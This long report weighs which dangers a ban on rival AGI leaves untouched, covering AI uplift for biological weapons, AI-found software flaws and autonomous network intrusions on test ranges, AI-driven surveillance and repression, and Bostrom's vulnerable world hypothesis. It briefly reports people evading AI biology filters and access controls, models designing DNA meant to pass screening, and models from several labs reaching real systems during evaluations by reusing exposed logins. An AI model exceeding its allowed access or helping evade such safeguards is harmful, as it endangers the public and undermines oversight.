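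In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model might have crossed CB-1, so the company treats it as if it had. The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert average of 0.221. Biologists who tried to plan an attack using a version without safeguards rated its uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. They found it very good at logistics and reviewing literature, but it made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and produced few new ideas. People who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors more often, so a beginner would probably get less reliable help than an expert.

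Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later and reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had been less sure about an earlier model, Mythos 5, calling its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The definition of CB-2 has also changed. In April it covered any model that could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted then that many models already gave significant help under a very literal reading of the definition, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match what it meant. The newer wording is clearer, but it lets a model speed up an expert team considerably without crossing the threshold.

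The April card also describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 mistakes that would each ruin the procedure. People who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best attempt still contained two, and even someone with perfect instructions would have had to do the laboratory work.

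In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Teams used the model to work on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but doubts that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. That doubt is reasonable, since Anthropic has not said what score would cross the threshold.

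CB-1 is the most important threshold for a narrow mandate because a developer already treats its non-AGI models as possibly able to help people with basic training make known weapons.

### Protections that do not depend on a ban

Most people who want to make a virus must order DNA from a company. Many companies compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening also covers attackers who don't use AI, whom limits on AI would not affect. But some companies do not screen, and Righetti thinks a determined attacker could probably get past this obstacle. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens in a test of designing DNA that avoids screening. Anthropic doubts that the test predicts success in a real laboratory and plans to drop it.

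AI companies add their own protections. Anthropic filters out dangerous biology questions as users ask them, pays people who find ways round the filters, and guards its models against theft. It releases the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos 5.2, which is for organisations it has vetted (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Such filters also obstruct honest scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company began blocking about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring risky work such as virology.

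The safeguards of 2025 were weak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses. Newer filters are probably better, but skilled users still get past Anthropic's controls. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic was concerned that researchers linked to hostile states routinely evade its access controls, though it did not conclude that an attack was near. Such researchers already have laboratories and training, so the obstacles that stop novices would not stop them.

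Forecasters think that safeguards and screening together could remove most of the added risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. But those protections included a ban on open weights for the most capable models, better defences against misuse, and compulsory DNA screening in major economies. People have already downloaded models only a few months behind the best public ones, and they can remove their safeguards.

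A ban on AGI would slow the arrival of stronger open-weight models, which no company can filter after release. It would also give slow laboratory trials time to catch up with the models in use, and governments time to make DNA screening compulsory. But the ban would not require any government to use that time well.

The risk also depends on how the ban is enforced. Destroying GPU clusters would take the most capable models away from attackers, but no company would monitor the models left on home computers. A cap on training would keep the filtered services running. Under either method, compulsory DNA screening would probably do more than the ban to stop a lone attacker, and it requires neither an AGI nor an international monopoly on building one.

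## Cyberattacks with permitted AI

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or materials, so AI can do far more of the work than it can in a biological attack. Most of the steps are things AI agents already do for honest programmers, such as reading code, writing programs and trying again when something fails.

### Finding flaws

Many attacks start from a flaw, a software mistake that lets outsiders do something the software's owner never intended. The attacker must find a flaw, write an exploit (a program that uses it) and then work through the victim's network to whatever is worth stealing or shutting down. Each step used to take a skilled person, and such people are scarce. An AI model can check far more code than a person can, and its users can run many copies to attack many networks at once.

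Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first and repair them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in 2025.

Public records show the same surge. By 18 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, a higher total than in any full year before 2026, and it credits language models for finding so many (Krebs, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing its total for the year above 5,100. A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month (Krebs, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100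 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported that attackers had used about 1% of those AI had found by July (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That figure includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers may exploit other flaws later. The total number of exploited flaws is also rising. Google's security researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). That is about two-thirds more per month, while the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled between January and August.

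### Finding outruns fixing

A repair protects nobody until the people who maintain the software have checked and released it and users have installed it. The best public evidence on how long this takes comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has since April let software makers and security researchers use its strongest models to look for flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 2 November it stood as follows:

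| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The stages overlap because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a stricter count, based only on the status shown in Anthropic's public ledger: 217 repairs, with another 4,866 flaws reported but not marked as fixed (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's count of 629 also includes repairs that maintainers released without answering the report, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German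 comparison of the two counts. Anthropic's count is therefore the better measure of how much software is now safer. Neither count covers what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Anthropic calls human review of its AI's findings the rate-limiting step, and sending out unchecked reports only passes the work on to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six more described real but minor ones. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This suggests that careful checking works, though nobody has yet done it for tens of thousands of findings.

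Security fixes can also help attackers until users receive them. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in the browser's open code before the update reaches users, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to exploit published fixes than to discover new flaws, which would explain why exploitation is rising without a surge in attacks on unknown flaws.

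### Running whole intrusions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. A later version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated industrial control system, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

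AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

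Several test conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network, so an intrusion that a security team might have noticed in the second hour could continue for fifteen hours. The simulated company had not installed the latest updates, and a mistake in the range's router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But a larger budget, better tools or a person guiding the agent could have improved the models' results.

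*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's policy sets a "Critical" threshold for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit serious flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold.

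However, attackers do not need the strongest model. When AISI tested open-weight models in mid-2026, the best one was as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. If the gap holds, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. A cap on training could prevent or delay that, which would probably be the mandate's most useful effect against cyberattacks.

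Real attacks lag behind the tests. In September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors reported intruders using agent software designed for authorised security tests, combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one of these programs, Artex, against the European Commission.

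The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, then, AI mostly lets people carry out familiar attacks faster, more cheaply and more often. Models have also carried out such attacks without a criminal directing them. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

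### Who gains in the long run

Those who expect defenders to win argue that a program contains a limited number of serious flaws. A company can search its code before release, when no attacker has seen it, and repaired flaws stay closed. If AI makes the search cheap, new software could ship with few flaws left for attackers to find. Mozilla's experience and Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets both support this.

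Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, at least for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely. A criminal loses little if their agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change the software on its ward computers could harm patients if the agent makes a mistake, so somebody has to test and approve each change. Attackers also have an easier task because they need only one way into a system.

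Factories, water companies and hospitals also keep machines for decades without updating them, and some makers have stopped issuing fixes or gone out of business. Richard Horne, who leads the NCSC, warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can now find and exploit flaws that organisations have tolerated for far too long (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

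Both sides are probably right about different software. Browsers, phones and large cloud services update themselves and belong to companies that can afford thousands of repairs a year, so their defenders may well gain the advantage. Attackers will keep their advantage longest in code that a few volunteers maintain and in old machines, which include much of the equipment that keeps people alive.

A ban on training stronger models would help defenders somewhat. Maintainers could work through the flaws that today's models find, without a better model adding thousands more every few months. Because they are short of time, a pause would help them more than another improvement in AI. The ban would not help a water company that has no plan to replace its pumps' controllers.

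Destroying GPU clusters would have a more mixed effect. Criminals would lose their rented agents, but defenders would also lose the models that search their code, and the exploits people had already written would still work.

### Costly or devastating

Almost all attacks of this kind would be expensive, but victims could recover by restoring data from backups, reinstalling software and buying new machines. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it makes them faster and more efficient. Most criminals want money and most spies want secrets, and neither group would gain from the collapse of an economy it depends on.

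Past cyberattacks have also done far less damage than civilizational devastation would require. NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, did roughly $10 billion of damage and is often called the most destructive cyberattack in history. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year. To meet the economic threshold in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation, attackers would have to cause losses of over $50 trillion a year for more than a decade, or about 5,000 times the damage of NotPetya every year.

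A cyberattack could come closer to that level by setting off a larger disaster. It could cause a power failure that spans several large countries and wrecks equipment that takes years to replace, so that water, food and medicine run short. It could also start a nuclear war if a government believes an intrusion into its warning systems is the start of an attack. Either would more likely come from a government at war than from a criminal gang.

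AI makes the power failure easier to attempt, since fewer specialists could attack more companies at once. But a model that can take over one simulated control system in three of ten attempts is far from able to keep many different grids down while engineers try to restart them. There is little evidence on the chance of escalation to war. Devastation therefore deserves some weight, though much less than the near certainty of expensive attacks that stop well short of it. Those attacks can still kill people, for example when a hospital has to turn ambulances away.

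### The hacking an enforcer would have to stop

An anti-rival mandate does give the enforcer a reason to stop hackers who could create a rival AGI or hide one. The clearest case is the theft of the enforcer's own weights. This could be harder to recover from than a break-in at a hospital, because the enforcer might never find every copy.

The monitoring system is the other target. Someone who falsified records of where AI chips are, or fed inspectors false readings of what the chips are doing, could hide a forbidden training run for months. The most likely attacker is a government with a secret AGI project, which would have skilled staff, plenty of money and access to every legal AI model.

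Zero Energy is more worrying for an enforcer than for most companies. AISI cautions that few real organisations resemble the range, because it is small and has no cloud services or legacy systems. An isolated facility built to guard an AGI might resemble it. But the facility would also have people watching the network around the clock and an AGI that could help defend it, neither of which the range had. The enforcer could probably keep out an attacker who had only legal AI, unless that attacker had help from inside.

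Some of this work would protect other people too. Data centres run much of the same open-source software as everyone else, so if the enforcer reported the flaws it found in that software, hospitals that install updates would be safer. The enforcer might also protect the power stations that supply its data centres, though it could buy generators instead. But the order gives it no reason to secure a grid on another continent, or even to warn a hospital that criminals are already in its network.

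The order could give the enforcer a reason to leave some software flaws open. To break into a hidden data centre, which MIRI's proposals would allow in an emergency, the enforcer would want a flaw that nobody else knew about. Reporting it to the software's maintainers would let the suspects close it. If hospitals ran the same software, they would stay exposed until somebody else found the flaw, and that person might be a criminal. Intelligence agencies already have to choose between reporting flaws and keeping them secret, and governments can tell them to weigh public safety against the value of access. An enforcer told only to block rival AGI would have no instruction to consider the hospitals' safety.

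## AI-supported authoritarian rule in countries that obey the ban

When someone uses legal AI to make a virus or break into a hospital's systems, some country's police will try to stop them, but a government that uses it against its own people controls the police. Such a government can comply with the ban by building no AGI, admitting every inspector and declaring every chip, and still use AI to read its citizens' messages and arrest the organisers of a protest before it starts. Because the mandate only blocks rival AGI, it gives the enforcer no reason to interfere.

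### The people rulers depend on

To repress a country, a ruler needs others to watch people, delete what they write, arrest them and, if arrests fail, fight them in the streets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, describes two ways in which this dependence restrains a government. The government must not anger its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Their members can also refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation.

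AI weakens both restraints by doing part of the officers' work. Cameras and phones already record far more than officers could look at. Software can recognise faces, transcribe calls, read messages and give officers a short list of people to deal with. A government can then watch everyone with a staff that could once have watched only a few suspects. It can pick that small staff for loyalty and pay them well, and fewer of them will be people who might warn a suspect or deliberately lose a file.

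AI could greatly reduce the cost of surveillance. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and one officer can read the messages of 200 people a day. Reading everyone's messages would take 250,000 officers. If an AI model could read a day's messages from one person for 0.04 cents, the price Roodman and Bye give for answering a hard science question, covering the whole country would cost $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. Most governments could afford it even if the true cost were ten times higher.

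AI can replace some of the people a ruler relies on more easily than others. Legal AI is good at surveillance and censorship, which are mostly looking and reading. Arrests still require police officers, and holding a city requires soldiers. Autonomous weapons could replace some of those soldiers, and a drone that picks its own targets doesn't need anything close to AGI. For now, though, a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd can't be sure they will obey. AI mainly helps such a ruler by making that order necessary less often, since police who find the organisers early may be able to stop a crowd from gathering.

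### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether AI helps an authoritarian government stay in control. They matched news reports of unrest in Chinese prefectures with records of local government purchases. ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* reports that the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million contracts. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other public security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition AI. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

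When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

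It was harder to tell whether the purchases prevented unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause it. The researchers therefore used local weather, which police cannot control and which affects whether people join protests already happening elsewhere in China. In prefectures whose agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect roughly in half.

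Cameras alone made no difference. AI purchases by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference either, which counts against the idea that well-run prefectures simply buy more technology and have less unrest. However, prefectures did not receive the AI at random, and in some versions of the analysis the main effect was barely statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But even facial recognition, an old, specialised technology that no proposed AGI threshold would catch, apparently let a government prevent some protests with fewer police.

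The contracts also strengthened the suppliers. Within two years of its first contract with an agency in a place that had seen unrest, a company had produced about ten (49%) more software products, many of them for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Under a ban on AGI, such contracts would continue to fund better surveillance software.

### Censorship and exports since 2025

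Language models likewise replace people who read for a living. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party’s AI* (2025) describes how China's Communist Party uses these models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The institute tested Chinese models on 200 images and found that they censor politically sensitive pictures as well as text, according to StratNews Global. Other systems delete posts within seconds. *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, by Yeung for CNN, reports that AI is also used in courts and prisons, where it monitors inmates' moods, and that officials use it to predict demonstrations. This evidence shows what the government is doing with AI but, unlike the research on facial recognition, does not measure how much dissent the systems prevent.

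Governments that cannot build such systems can buy them. A summary of the institute's report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025), calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Steve Feldstein and Joshi write in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that only a few repressive states used AI in this way in 2021, but that states with little money or expertise can now do so because advanced models have become cheaper to run.

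Feldstein and Joshi also report that the average digital repression score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. China, Russia and Myanmar became more repressive, as did countries that had scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. They regard AI as a major cause, but the scores also include internet shutdowns and disinformation, which a government can carry out without AI, so the scores alone can't establish whether it is.

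Democracies use many of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that several American police departments have worked with private companies on predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (October 2026) concludes that both democratic and authoritarian governments use technology in ways that erode human rights. In a democracy, however, courts, newspapers and voters can still object.

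### Suppliers that refuse

A company that supplies AI to a security service can refuse to take part in repression, as officers once could. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that between January and July it had found and disrupted operations in which state-linked organisations, government contractors and spyware vendors used Claude to build and run surveillance. Some of the operations targeted dissidents who had fled abroad. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises the cases and a response from Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. The group's researchers want AI companies to refuse more of these requests, notify people and preserve the evidence.

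A dispute in the United States has tested whether an AI supplier can limit how its own government uses its products. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one.

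*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had earlier found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government declined to rule out mass surveillance in writing, and the appeals court treated the supplier's power to object as a danger in itself, though none of this proves that the government planned such surveillance.

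A government can also avoid the problem by using open-weight models, since no company can see what a security service does with a model on its own computers. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public models, so the government would lose little by switching.

### False alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the best case that AI will disappoint authoritarian rulers. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for how suspicious a person must look before it flags them. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags many harmless people, whose treatment may turn them and their families against the government. Raising the threshold spares harmless people but lets more opponents go undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian think no amount of data or engineering can remove this dilemma,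 because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour once they know they are being watched.

Suppose 5,000 of a country's 50 million adults are organising against the government, and a system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 organisers and about 500,000 other people. If officials made the system strict enough to wrongly flag only 5,000 people, it might detect just half the organisers, leaving 2,500 free to continue.

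Anastasopoulos and Lian see a cycle in China in which officials tighten control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it. Local officials, whose superiors judge them on stability, have reason to punish too many people and manipulate the figures. Citizens wear masks, write in code and move to private chats. In November 2022 people across the country protested against the government's covid lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper to avoid displaying forbidden words. Within weeks the government had lifted most restrictions.

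That is good evidence that surveillance does not make protest impossible, even in the country that has invested most in it. It is weaker evidence that surveillance fails, because the protesters changed a policy but the party stayed in power. Better AI also makes false alarms less of a problem for the government. At the price used above, a language model could recheck half a million flagged people more closely for a few hundred dollars. A government that wants to avoid a backlash can also block flagged people's train tickets or promotions instead of arresting them all, which angers people less and may be enough to keep them at home.

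Opponents also gain from technology. Feldstein and Joshi point to Hungary, where the exposure of corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent, and to Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters organised on social media and forced their leaders from office. These examples are encouraging, but Hungary still held elections that the opposition could win. The cases are weaker evidence about closed regimes, where people have no such vote and the state controls more of what they can read.

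### Whether such rule could become permanent

Repression of this kind would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never escape it. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the worst of them soon fell or softened. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the killing in the Soviet Union and China declined greatly after Stalin and Mao died. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

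Caplan thinks the world was lucky, and that the regimes' weak point was succession, since a regime can survive as long as each new leader is as ruthless as the last. In a 2010 Econlib post, he argued that the Soviet Union fell because leaders of Mikhail Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power", whereas Stalin, in their position, would have murdered a few million people to keep it.

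A regime could try to raise its future leaders in ignorance of freer and richer countries. But while it has rivals, it needs leaders who understand them, or it will fall dangerously behind. Some of those leaders then lose faith in the system. The extracts from the chapter published by Econlib (2005) therefore end by warning that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. The great political danger is movement towards world government, because a government with no rivals could shut out every outside example. Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib (2008)). *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a rough guess of below 1% for such a lasting regime.

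Of the ways such a regime can end, popular revolt is the one that legal AI does most to prevent. 80,000 Hours adds revolt and defeat by foreign powers to Caplan's list. The Chinese data suggest that even facial recognition reduces unrest, and systems that can read everyone's messages should reduce it further. Revolt becomes rarer and harder to organise, but a government that depends on human soldiers can still lose their support.

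The AI that the mandate allows would leave a dictator's succession problem mostly unsolved. A ruler could have AI search thirty years of a candidate's messages for signs of doubt, but an ambitious candidate will know this and hide any doubts, and will control the whole system after taking office. 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator could avoid this problem by giving an AI full control of the military, surveillance and cybersecurity, with orders to pursue the same goals forever. An AI that could run a state unsupervised would be an AGI, or very close to one, so the mandate forbids it, and this is the mandate's most important protection against permanent tyranny.

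Even so, legal AI may make a half-hearted successor less of a threat to the regime. Gorbachev would not kill millions of people to save the Soviet system, but a leader like him might leave a surveillance system running if all it did was stop a few thousand dissidents from meeting. If AI lets leaders hold on to power with less cruelty, Caplan's explanation for why such regimes end becomes less reassuring.

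The elite would also still see the example of other countries. AI can help censors hide foreign news from ordinary citizens, but future ministers and generals need to know what rival countries are doing. The ban might slightly weaken the pressure to stay open to the outside world. If no country may build AGI, a closed regime need not fear that a freer one will use it to pull far ahead, so isolation would do it less harm. It would still have to compete in trade, weapons and every other technology.

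*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A government cannot threaten an AI agent with prison, so it can never count on the agent's loyalty, and the more workers AI replaces, the more idle and angry citizens the government will have. The argument about loyalty applies much more to unpredictable autonomous agents than to face-matching software. The argument about workers depends on AI that can do most jobs, which is roughly what the mandate forbids. Under a ban, the state would still need its workers, so it would have fewer idle opponents, but strikes could still bring it to a halt.

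Legal AI could therefore add decades to a dictatorship's life without making it permanent. The dictatorship could still end as long as other governments exist and another person has to succeed each ruler. A permanent worldwide tyranny would also need a way to remove the other governments.

### Whether the order makes it worse

Caplan worried that governments would use exaggerated fears of doom as an excuse to unite, and that their union would be a greater threat to humanity than the one they united against. 80,000 Hours takes this worry seriously but thinks the world may need strong international institutions to control dangerous technologies, and is unsure how to weigh the two risks. A worldwide ban on AGI is the kind of project Caplan had in mind. It stops well short of world government, but it needs an authority that can act inside any country, including those that never agreed to the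 ban.

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian could misuse the powers their ban requires. A government could accuse a troublesome scientist of forbidden research, or use the search for hidden chips as a pretext to raid an opposition newspaper. Once all but small clusters are in monitored facilities, anyone who needs a large AI service must rely on a facility the state can shut down.

Proponents of the mandate answer that governments already have similar powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Proponents would also limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and putting them under the control of several countries. These safeguards would work best where courts are independent. In a country without independent courts, a register of AI chips would add little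 to what the police can already do. The new powers therefore probably matter most in weak democracies, where a future leader could inherit them.

The terms of the agreement could also help authoritarian governments. To persuade reluctant countries to join, Scher and colleagues suggest offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Surveillance is a permitted use, so a dictator could receive computing power as a reward for signing. China would be one of the two founding members of the council that governs the agreement. Other members might hesitate to punish China, or any other important signatory, for repression at home if doing so could make that country leave.

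Their main reply is that the alternative is far worse, since the few people in control of an aligned superintelligence could make their rule permanent. This is a convincing defence of a ban with no exceptions. A chip register gives a government some extra power over its citizens, whereas a superintelligence could give its owners power over every government. Preventing that is worth accepting a good deal of extra government power, provided the safeguards receive real attention.

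The reply is much weaker when the ban permits one AGI. It compares a world of inspectors with a world in which a few people control an AI that nobody can match, and an anti-rival mandate would create both at once. The enforcer's controllers would have the only AGI and a worldwide monitoring network for it to use. They might then seize power outright, which is a separate danger, but the monitoring would be a threat even if they never tried.

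In the MIRI proposal, human inspectors and interviewers do much of the monitoring, and any of them could refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it. An enforcer could do most of this work without them, which would remove that safeguard, just as replacing secret police officers with software would. To find hidden AGI projects, the enforcer would also collect a great deal of information about scientists, companies and officials in every country. A government among its controllers could ask for the records of its own critics, and a mandate that only blocks rival AGI would not forbid the enforcer from handing them over.

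## Nanotechnology, mirror life and technologies not yet invented

A stricter threshold could take some legal AI away from attackers and secret police, but no rule about AI can stop a dangerous technology that isn't AI. Researchers have closely studied two candidates, factories that would assemble products atom by atom and bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. People may also invent dangerous things that nobody has yet imagined. Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" makes the best-known argument for taking that possibility seriously.

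### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has pulled one out yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

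Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not then have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but some of the banned physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity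 and face execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many pursue money or power, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

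He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about | What an anti-rival mandate changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | So many people can cause mass destruction that some will | Nothing, unless the weapon is an AGI |
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | It ends the race for AGI but not races for other weapons |
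| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | Very many people each do slight damage that adds up | Nothing |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, ruinous risk | Nothing, unless the technology is an AGI |

In the "easy nukes" type, a technology that is harder to use must be more destructive to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

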